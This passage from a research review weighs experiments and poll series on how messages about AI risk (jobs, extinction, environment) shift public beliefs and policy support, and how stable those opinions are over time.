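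People's opinions of messages are also a poor guide to their effects. In the AI Impacts poll, people found the argument about music among the most compelling, but it was among the least effective at raising their estimates of risk. Trippenbach and colleagues report a similar problem with the message that did best in their own study. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely linked the danger with politics and often thought they were responsible for retraining themselves.

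Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could change its score considerably. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme averaged zero. The abstract overstates the result when it calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", because it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

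Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction should fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with things they can't relate to themselves. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly tested the first and third explanations on messages about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's readers didn't dismiss headlines about existential risk, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that people avoid reminders of death. But someone can accept that a danger is real and still not want to think about it for long enough to write to a politician.

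Trippenbach and colleagues also use Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low through the public warnings of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had talked to a chatbot. The timing suggests a link, but a news story about a particular death differs from a general warning in many ways besides its subject, and a search doesn't show that someone wants regulation.

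### Concern and willingness to act

Hoes and Gilardi measured how people judge risks, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people thought would move them to act, so both results can be right. Suppose 5 per cent of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 8 per cent after reading about extinction and 12 per cent after reading about jobs. People comparing the messages side by side would probably rank jobs first and extinction last, even though the extinction message increased signatures by more than half. The extinction message could do so without making anyone less worried about jobs.

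A larger experiment measured policy demands and willingness to act in the same people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements by an invented politician about automation and AI:

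- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on Change.org. Participants could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition, or none.

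| | Politicians should intervene | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 64% | 45% |
| After the optimistic statement | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| After the balanced statement | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| After the pessimistic statement | +6.7 points | no clear change |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action but did not clearly make people more willing to act themselves. Only two of the three statements reduced mobilisation, although Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces it. Both included good news, which may have made a petition seem less urgent.

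Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did when they got the link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed how many people signed. The gap between what people said they would do and what they did is a reason for caution about Trippenbach and colleagues' test, which relied entirely on what people thought would move them.

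Some readers may also have quit, which would weaken the random assignment. They had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing. The control group had 531 to 654 more people than each of the other groups, although the researchers may have planned a larger control group.

### Do beliefs move more than policy preferences?

In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, all participants read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education, and others read a matching article on its risks. The risks included surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the experiment mostly tested messages about everyday harms.

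On a seven-point scale, the positive article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on these areas and on quality of life by 0.40 points, and the negative one lowered them by 0.80. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation, but by only 0.21 points, and the positive one didn't reduce it. The p-values suggest that answers to single questions had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which would make the effect on regulation about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 or 0.5 for expectations.

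Support for developing AI further seems to have changed more than support for regulation. According to the article, support for further development fell by 0.67 points after the negative text and rose by 0.24 after the positive one. But the article gives the same figures and p-values for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one set may be a copying error.

The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on the mock article, but applied no such test to the control group. They analysed 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the other two groups. Excluding the people who spent the least time on the article probably made the effects look larger than they would be among everyone who sees such an article.

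*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found a similar pattern on a different subject. The study assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts claimed that AI could greatly reduce energy use and carbon emissions in buildings, and two warned that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. In each pair, one text cited a scientist or scientific study and the other cited a news article, but the source made little difference to most answers.

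Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The positive texts raised belief that AI would be good for the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by 4.2 points after the positive texts and rose by 5.4 after the negative ones, but either change could be due to chance.

In standard deviations, the effects in the two experiments were roughly as follows.

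| Message | Belief about AI's effects | Support for regulation | Support for subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article on benefits | +0.2 to +0.3 | no fall detected | not asked |
| News article on risks | −0.4 to −0.5 | +0.1 | not asked |
| Environmental benefits | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Environmental harms | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Beliefs moved several times further than support for regulation, but the effect on subsidies shows that policy preferences aren't always so stable. Brodeur and colleagues asked whether the government should help pay for AI-enabled heating and cooling. The positive texts were about energy use in buildings, which gave readers a direct reason to say yes. The negative texts were about the electricity AI itself uses and had much less effect on the answers.

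A message's measured effect may therefore depend more on how closely the question matches the message than on whether it asks about a belief or a policy. People who have just read that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland can report that AI is bad for the environment by repeating the text, without changing their outlook. Some of FrameWorks' participants may have done this with messages about biased AI. To support regulation, people must also think that regulation would work and that the government should be the one to act, and none of the texts argued for that.

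Existing opinions could also explain part of the difference. In the environmental experiment, the control group's average support for regulation was already 42 on a scale from −100 to 100, while its support for subsidies was near neutral, at 7. People may have had firmer views on regulating companies than on subsidizing smart thermostats, which few had probably considered.

Battiston and colleagues' results also show that people connect problems to solutions only loosely. The pessimistic statement made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view on intervention. But when people chose from a list of policies, all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. Since even the optimistic statement did this, thinking about the subject may have mattered more than what people read about it. Support for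 some policies did depend on the statement. Readers of the pessimistic statement were more likely than readers of the optimistic one to want a tax on robots, while the optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for innovation tax credits by more than 3 points.

The texts sometimes affected opinions on matters they didn't mention. Brodeur and colleagues' negative texts lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, and the negative news article reduced trust in science. Readers of both the positive and negative environmental texts rated themselves as *less* informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. They may have realized how little they knew after reading a few surprising facts.

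### China, misuse and loss of control

None of these experiments tested the argument that the United States must develop AI before China does. It could reduce support for regulation by making delay seem dangerous, or increase support by making an uncontrolled race seem dangerous. To find out which, researchers could give everyone the same description of AI's risks and give a randomly chosen half an extra paragraph about China.

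The experiments also didn't compare a catastrophe caused by people with one caused by AI alone. The closest comparison is in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, where messages about weapons of mass destruction performed modestly and those about existential risk performed worst. A weapon is easier to picture than a machine that escapes control, and Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so. But the messages differed in more than who was to blame. A fair test would describe the same number of deaths from the same virus and change only whether a terrorist or an AI system decided to release it.

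### Is AI an unusually easy subject to frame?

People know little about AI, so their opinions about it might be easier to change than their opinions on taxes or immigration. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only 24 per cent correctly said that chatbots work by prediction, fewer than the third expected from random guessing among the three answers.

However, the effects don't look unusual for communication research. Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, cites a summary of 149 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) of human communication. The average effect was a correlation of 0.21, which is equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations between two groups of equal size (2 × 0.21 ÷ √(1 − 0.21²)). A meta-analysis of advertising found an average correlation of 0.19, or about 0.39 standard deviations.

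Only the larger effects on beliefs about AI reach that level. Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by perhaps 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, if answers on their five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.25. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by about 0.14. The 149 meta-analyses are a loose comparison because not all of them concern changes in attitude. Sentience Institute notes that those that do tend to find small or very small effects, and warns that short messages in artificial settings may be a poor guide to real campaigns. Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner's meta-analysis of framing effects in politics, which is closer to the subject, describes them in its title as "Real, but Limited".

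Very short messages have even less effect on opinions about AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, from 2021, tested two one-sentence frames. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent with no frame, 59 per cent after a sentence about making people safer and solving the world's problems, and 55 per cent after one warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The 400-word articles from 2024 had larger effects, perhaps because they gave people several reasons instead of one, but public knowledge of AI had also changed a great deal between the studies.

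Most of these experiments gave people only one side of the argument, but in ordinary life people hear warnings and promises together. The best evidence on how people respond to both comes from Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which raised demand for intervention by 4 points. That is closer to the effect of the pessimistic statement (+6.7) than to that of the optimistic one (−2.6), so warnings may influence people more than promises when they hear both. In the news and environmental experiments, too, the negative texts changed beliefs more than the positive ones. But the balanced statement contained pledges both to promote AI and to protect workers, so readers who accepted either half had a reason to want politicians to intervene.

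## Are default frames stable, and do shifts last?

The experiments on messages about AI measured people's answers soon after they read the messages. An effect that disappears within a week is of little use to a campaign or to a government that wants to know what the public will accept next year.

An opinion can be stable in three different senses:

- The same person gives the same answer when asked again later.
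- The percentages for the whole population stay the same, whoever is behind them.
- A person keeps the view after hearing arguments against it.

An opinion can be stable in one of these senses without being stable in the others.

### A steady total made of changing people

Suppose researchers ask the same people in January and in June what they picture when they hear "AI", and 40 per cent describe a robot each time. In this invented example, people's January and June answers compare as follows.

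| | Robot in June | Something else in June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in January | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Something else in January | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

In each of the two months, 40 per cent of people pictured a robot, but only 25 per cent did so both times. Fifteen per cent stopped picturing one and another 15 per cent started, so 30 per cent changed while the total stayed the same. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 40 per cent of people habitually picture a robot.

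Researchers summarise such a table with a test–retest correlation, which measures how well people's first answers predict their second. It is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if the first answers are no help. If the January answers had no bearing on the June ones, 16 per cent of people would still picture a robot twice by chance (0.40 × 0.40). The correlation here is the excess over that figure as a share of the largest possible excess:

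(0.25 − 0.16) ÷ (0.40 − 0.16) = 0.375

The correlation between respondents' first and second answers does not reflect a change that everybody shares. If every respondent raised their estimate of extinction risk by 10 points, the correlation would still be 1. Researchers therefore also need to report the average answer from each survey.

A low correlation between answers in two interviews could mean that people changed their minds, or that their views were stable but the question measured them poorly. A third interview can help separate these explanations. Suppose the correlation is 0.375 from January to June and again from June to the next January. If each person has a fixed leaning and their answers scatter around it, the correlation between the two Januaries should also be about 0.375, because the scatter doesn't grow with time. If people report their views accurately but those views drift,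 the correlation between the two Januaries should be about 0.14 (0.375 × 0.375). When Converse compared American interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, so drifting opinions could not explain most of the inconsistency.

### Has anyone asked the same people twice?

The main gap in the evidence is that no published panel seems to have measured the same people's views on extinction from AI, or on loss of control, on two occasions months apart. Researchers also don't seem to have asked the same people twice what type of AI first comes to mind, so the stability of default frames is almost unstudied. Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies and too little use of validated measures among the critical gaps in research on AI opinion.

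Some of the data needed may already exist. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked its main questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, each time surveying about 1,300 adults from an online panel recruited by random sampling. Its report gives the percentages for both rounds, with breakdowns by party, age and use of AI. These tables can show whether the totals moved, but not how many people changed their answers. Pew also draws its respondents from a standing panel and could match the answers of anyone it has asked the same question more than once.

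Psychologists' scales of general attitudes to AI would be easier to retest, but a high test–retest correlation could mislead. Such a scale averages a person's replies to several statements, which cancels out much of the random variation in single replies. If a single statement had a test–retest correlation of 0.375, the average of 12 equally reliable statements would have one of about 0.88 (12 × 0.375 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.375)), provided that the errors were unrelated. The higher figure would show that people's general liking or distrust of AI was stable, but a single answer about extinction, such as a newspaper might quote, would still be unstable.

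### Do the totals hold?

Only questions with unchanged wording can show whether the public's answers have changed, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on AI opinion is rare. YouGov, for example, found 41 per cent of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that figure can't be added to YouGov's series on AI because respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

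Some American survey series are more useful. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives six readings on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share of people who think AI does more harm than good. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeated its open-ended question about the likely causes of human extinction.

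YouGov's series is the most directly about extinction. It repeats an April 2023 question about AI ending the human race. YouGov asked it again in a one-day survey of 1,989 adults in November 2023 (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two results from 2025.

| Series | Results |
|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
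| Gallup: more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| Existential Risk Observatory: AI named unprompted | 7% (December 2022), 12% (April 2023), 15% (April 2024), 24% (December 2025) |

In Gallup's polls, opinion fell by 9 points and then rose by 8 between 2023 and 2026, so comparing only those two years would suggest that it had not moved. Concern about extinction in the YouGov series also dipped and then mostly recovered. The last rise, from 37 to 43 per cent, is only just larger than chance would explain. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between them is nearly 6 (4 × √2).

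The Pew series looks more like a shift that lasted. The share who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. But the age makeup of that group has changed. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64, while the total was 52 per cent in both years. If Pew left out its description of AI in June, as it had in February, the latest figure isn't perfectly comparable with the others.

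Liberals and conservatives have similarly moved apart in how much they worry about AI causing human extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Some of this could come from a change in who calls themselves liberal. The parties don't differ on every worry about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50 per cent of one party and 51 per cent of the other were concerned about AI in daily life.

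Stability also depends on what people are worried about. In four YouGov surveys of American workers between July 2023 and June 2025, the share concerned that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours stayed at 34 or 35 per cent. Yet the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025. Workers may judge the risk to themselves from their own job, which they know well, and the effect on their industry from the news.

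Even the personal worry may have changed over time. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 24 per cent of employed Americans were at least somewhat concerned in May 2023 that AI might make their job obsolete. The figure was 21 per cent in April 2025 and 30 per cent in March 2026.

The Observatory's series shows the steepest rise in relative terms. With about 300 people in each round, the step from 12 to 15 per cent could easily be chance, but the step from 15 to 24 is unlikely to be. The Observatory admits that its method is rough. It also asked people for a probability of extinction, and says that the two questions usually showed similar trends. This agreement doesn't show whether the people who took surveys on Prolific in 2025 resembled those who did in 2022.

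### What a single event can do

An event can change these answers quickly. Between 21 and 23 January 2022, YouGov (2022) gave 1,747 British adults a list of possible causes of human extinction, and 43 per cent picked nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, YouGov used the list again and 61 per cent picked nuclear war. The figures for the other causes barely changed, with climate change going from 42 to 41 per cent. An unusually gloomy second sample would probably have picked several of the other causes more often too, so the invasion is the most likely explanation.

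The figure for nuclear war was 55 per cent in YouGov's 2023 poll, so two-thirds of the 18-point rise remained more than a year later. The fighting was still going on, though, and people kept hearing about it.

AI rose on the same list from 5 per cent in YouGov's 2016 poll to 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in 2023. The cause is harder to identify here because more than a year passed between the last two polls, during which ChatGPT appeared, the press covered AI heavily, and well-known researchers warned of extinction.

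No poll series isolates the effect of the AI incidents and public warnings of July to September 2026. Pew finished interviewing on 28 June, and Annenberg's second round was over by the end of July. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, but most of that rise could have come before the summer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, but a rise since an earlier poll would not by itself show whether the incidents, the warnings or the approaching midterm elections caused it. Politico and Quinnipiac also ran polls that month, but each asked its own questions about human survival, so they don't provide a before-and-after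 comparison either.

To isolate an incident's effect, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and after it, along with a question about something the incident shouldn't affect. A survey already under way when the news broke could also help. Researchers could compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after, after checking that the two groups were otherwise alike.

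### One evening of argument

News reminds people of a danger but seldom sets out the arguments on both sides. A public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 came closer to doing so. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that systems trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience had 13 minutes for questions.

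Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. Of about 180 people, 89 completed both surveys. Kestin and Soares used AI Impacts' general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but told respondents to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven probability ranges.

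The median moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, but the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. Confidence in these estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17 to 28 per cent.

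People who had heard less about the subject moved more.

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little changed their estimate, and all nine raised it. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, all nine would raise it once in 512 times (2⁹). Only two of the self-described experts changed their estimates. Both lowered them, but that would happen by chance one time in four, so there is little reason to think that the evening made experts less worried. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

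The event had no control group, so some of the change in answers could come from people answering the same question twice or wanting to be polite to the speaker. Asking a similar audience the same questions before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much. People who come to hear about a book with that title are also unusual. Before the event, 57 per cent of them put the risk at 40 per cent or higher, while the median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5 per cent.

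The familiarity result also has a weakness, because Kestin and Soares didn't ask people how much they had heard beforehand until the survey after the event. People who had just heard several surprising arguments might decide they had known little, and people who had heard nothing new might decide they had known a lot. In that case, whether people changed their minds would partly determine which familiarity group they ended up in. Nobody surveyed the audience again, so it is unknown whether the newcomers still gave the higher estimates in April.

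### Four months of argument

Experts who argued for much longer changed their views much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together specialists in threats to humanity and superforecasters, who have strong records of forecasting a wide range of events (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about the long-run threat from AI. Participants explained their probability estimates to one another and had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

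So much discussion should have brought the two sides closer together if they had been weighing evidence impartially. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when they couldn't soon be proven wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

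A more charitable explanation is that the two sides disagreed about something the discussion couldn't settle, such as how much weight to give a detailed argument about an unprecedented event. Either way, the forecasts were stable under argument, but that is no evidence that they were right. At least one side must have been far from the truth throughout the four months, unless the truth lay between them.

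Under Zaller and Feldman's model, newcomers should move more than experts because they hold fewer considerations. Suppose a newcomer holds three considerations about AI, one of which favours worry, and an expert holds 30, ten of which do. Each then hears three new reasons to worry. The share favouring worry rises from 33 to 67 per cent for the newcomer (4 out of 6), but only to 39 per cent for the expert (13 out of 33). In practice the gap would be larger, because the expert will already have heard most of the reasons.

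### How quickly do framing effects fade?

Researchers have followed framing effects over time on other political subjects. In *Getting Real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese showed people a news story with an economic frame, then measured their opinions immediately and again after a day, a week or two weeks. The effect was surprisingly persistent, especially among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. Perhaps people who know very little can't connect a new frame to anything they already know, while people who know a lot soon recall reasons against it.

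Fading matters more when people hear both sides. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman varied when people received opposing messages. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the messages as they received them kept their opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

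If the same is true of AI, someone who reads a warning about extinction and a rebuttal on the same page may end up about as worried as she was before. If she reads the same rebuttal three weeks after the warning, she may end up less worried than she was before reading either. In that second case, the rebuttal would look highly effective in a survey taken the day after she read it.

Researchers studying messages about AI risk have rarely, if ever, checked whether the effects fade. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Battiston, Brodeur and their colleagues, the 2024 experiment with news articles, the FrameWorks tests and the AI Impacts poll don't seem to have included a later measurement, so their results are evidence only of a message's initial effects.

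If a message's effect fades, detecting it in a follow-up survey takes a much larger sample. Suppose the effect is 0.16 standard deviations at first. By Lehr's rule, detecting it takes about 625 people per group. If the effect halves every week, it is 0.04 after two weeks, and detecting that takes about 10,000 per group. The first round has to be even larger because some participants will ignore the second invitation.

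A shift in public opinion may last even if the effect of a message fades in experiments. Participants usually see a message once, while news coverage repeats it, as it probably did with nuclear war in 2022. The higher level of concern about AI in Pew's surveys has lasted three years, far longer than one would expect from a single article. Continued coverage, personal experience with chatbots and new reasons for concern could each have sustained it.

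### Do people store their views on AI or assemble them?

For most of the public, the evidence fits Zaller and Feldman's account better than its rivals, although nobody has tested it with a panel on AI. The Ukraine war made nuclear extinction easier to call to mind, and people's answers changed accordingly. Newcomers at Harvard changed their answers when they heard new considerations, and on other subjects most people give extra weight to the last message they received. If people held fixed attitudes and merely reported them imprecisely, a recent message should make little difference. If the message had persuaded them, the change should last, but the effects that Chong and Druckman studied tended to fade.

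Converse's idea that many people answer almost at random explains even less of this. Some respondents surely do answer at random, but that would not make answers rise for one cause of extinction while staying steady for the others, or rise among liberals but not conservatives.

People who have thought hard about AI behave more as if they had stored an opinion. The tournament's participants kept their opinions through four months of argument, and eight of the ten self-described experts at Harvard stayed in the same range. These results can't settle the dispute, because Zaller and Feldman also expect people with many considerations to be steadier, even without a stored opinion.

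An experiment could test whether AI specialists have a stored opinion about the chance of extinction or work out an answer each time they are asked. Researchers could ask them for an estimate, then ask again two months later. Just before the second estimate, a random half would list reasons for optimism and the other half reasons for concern. Specialists with a stored opinion would repeat it whichever list they wrote. If they work out an answer each time, the two groups' estimates should diverge, though by less than those of newcomers given the same tasks.
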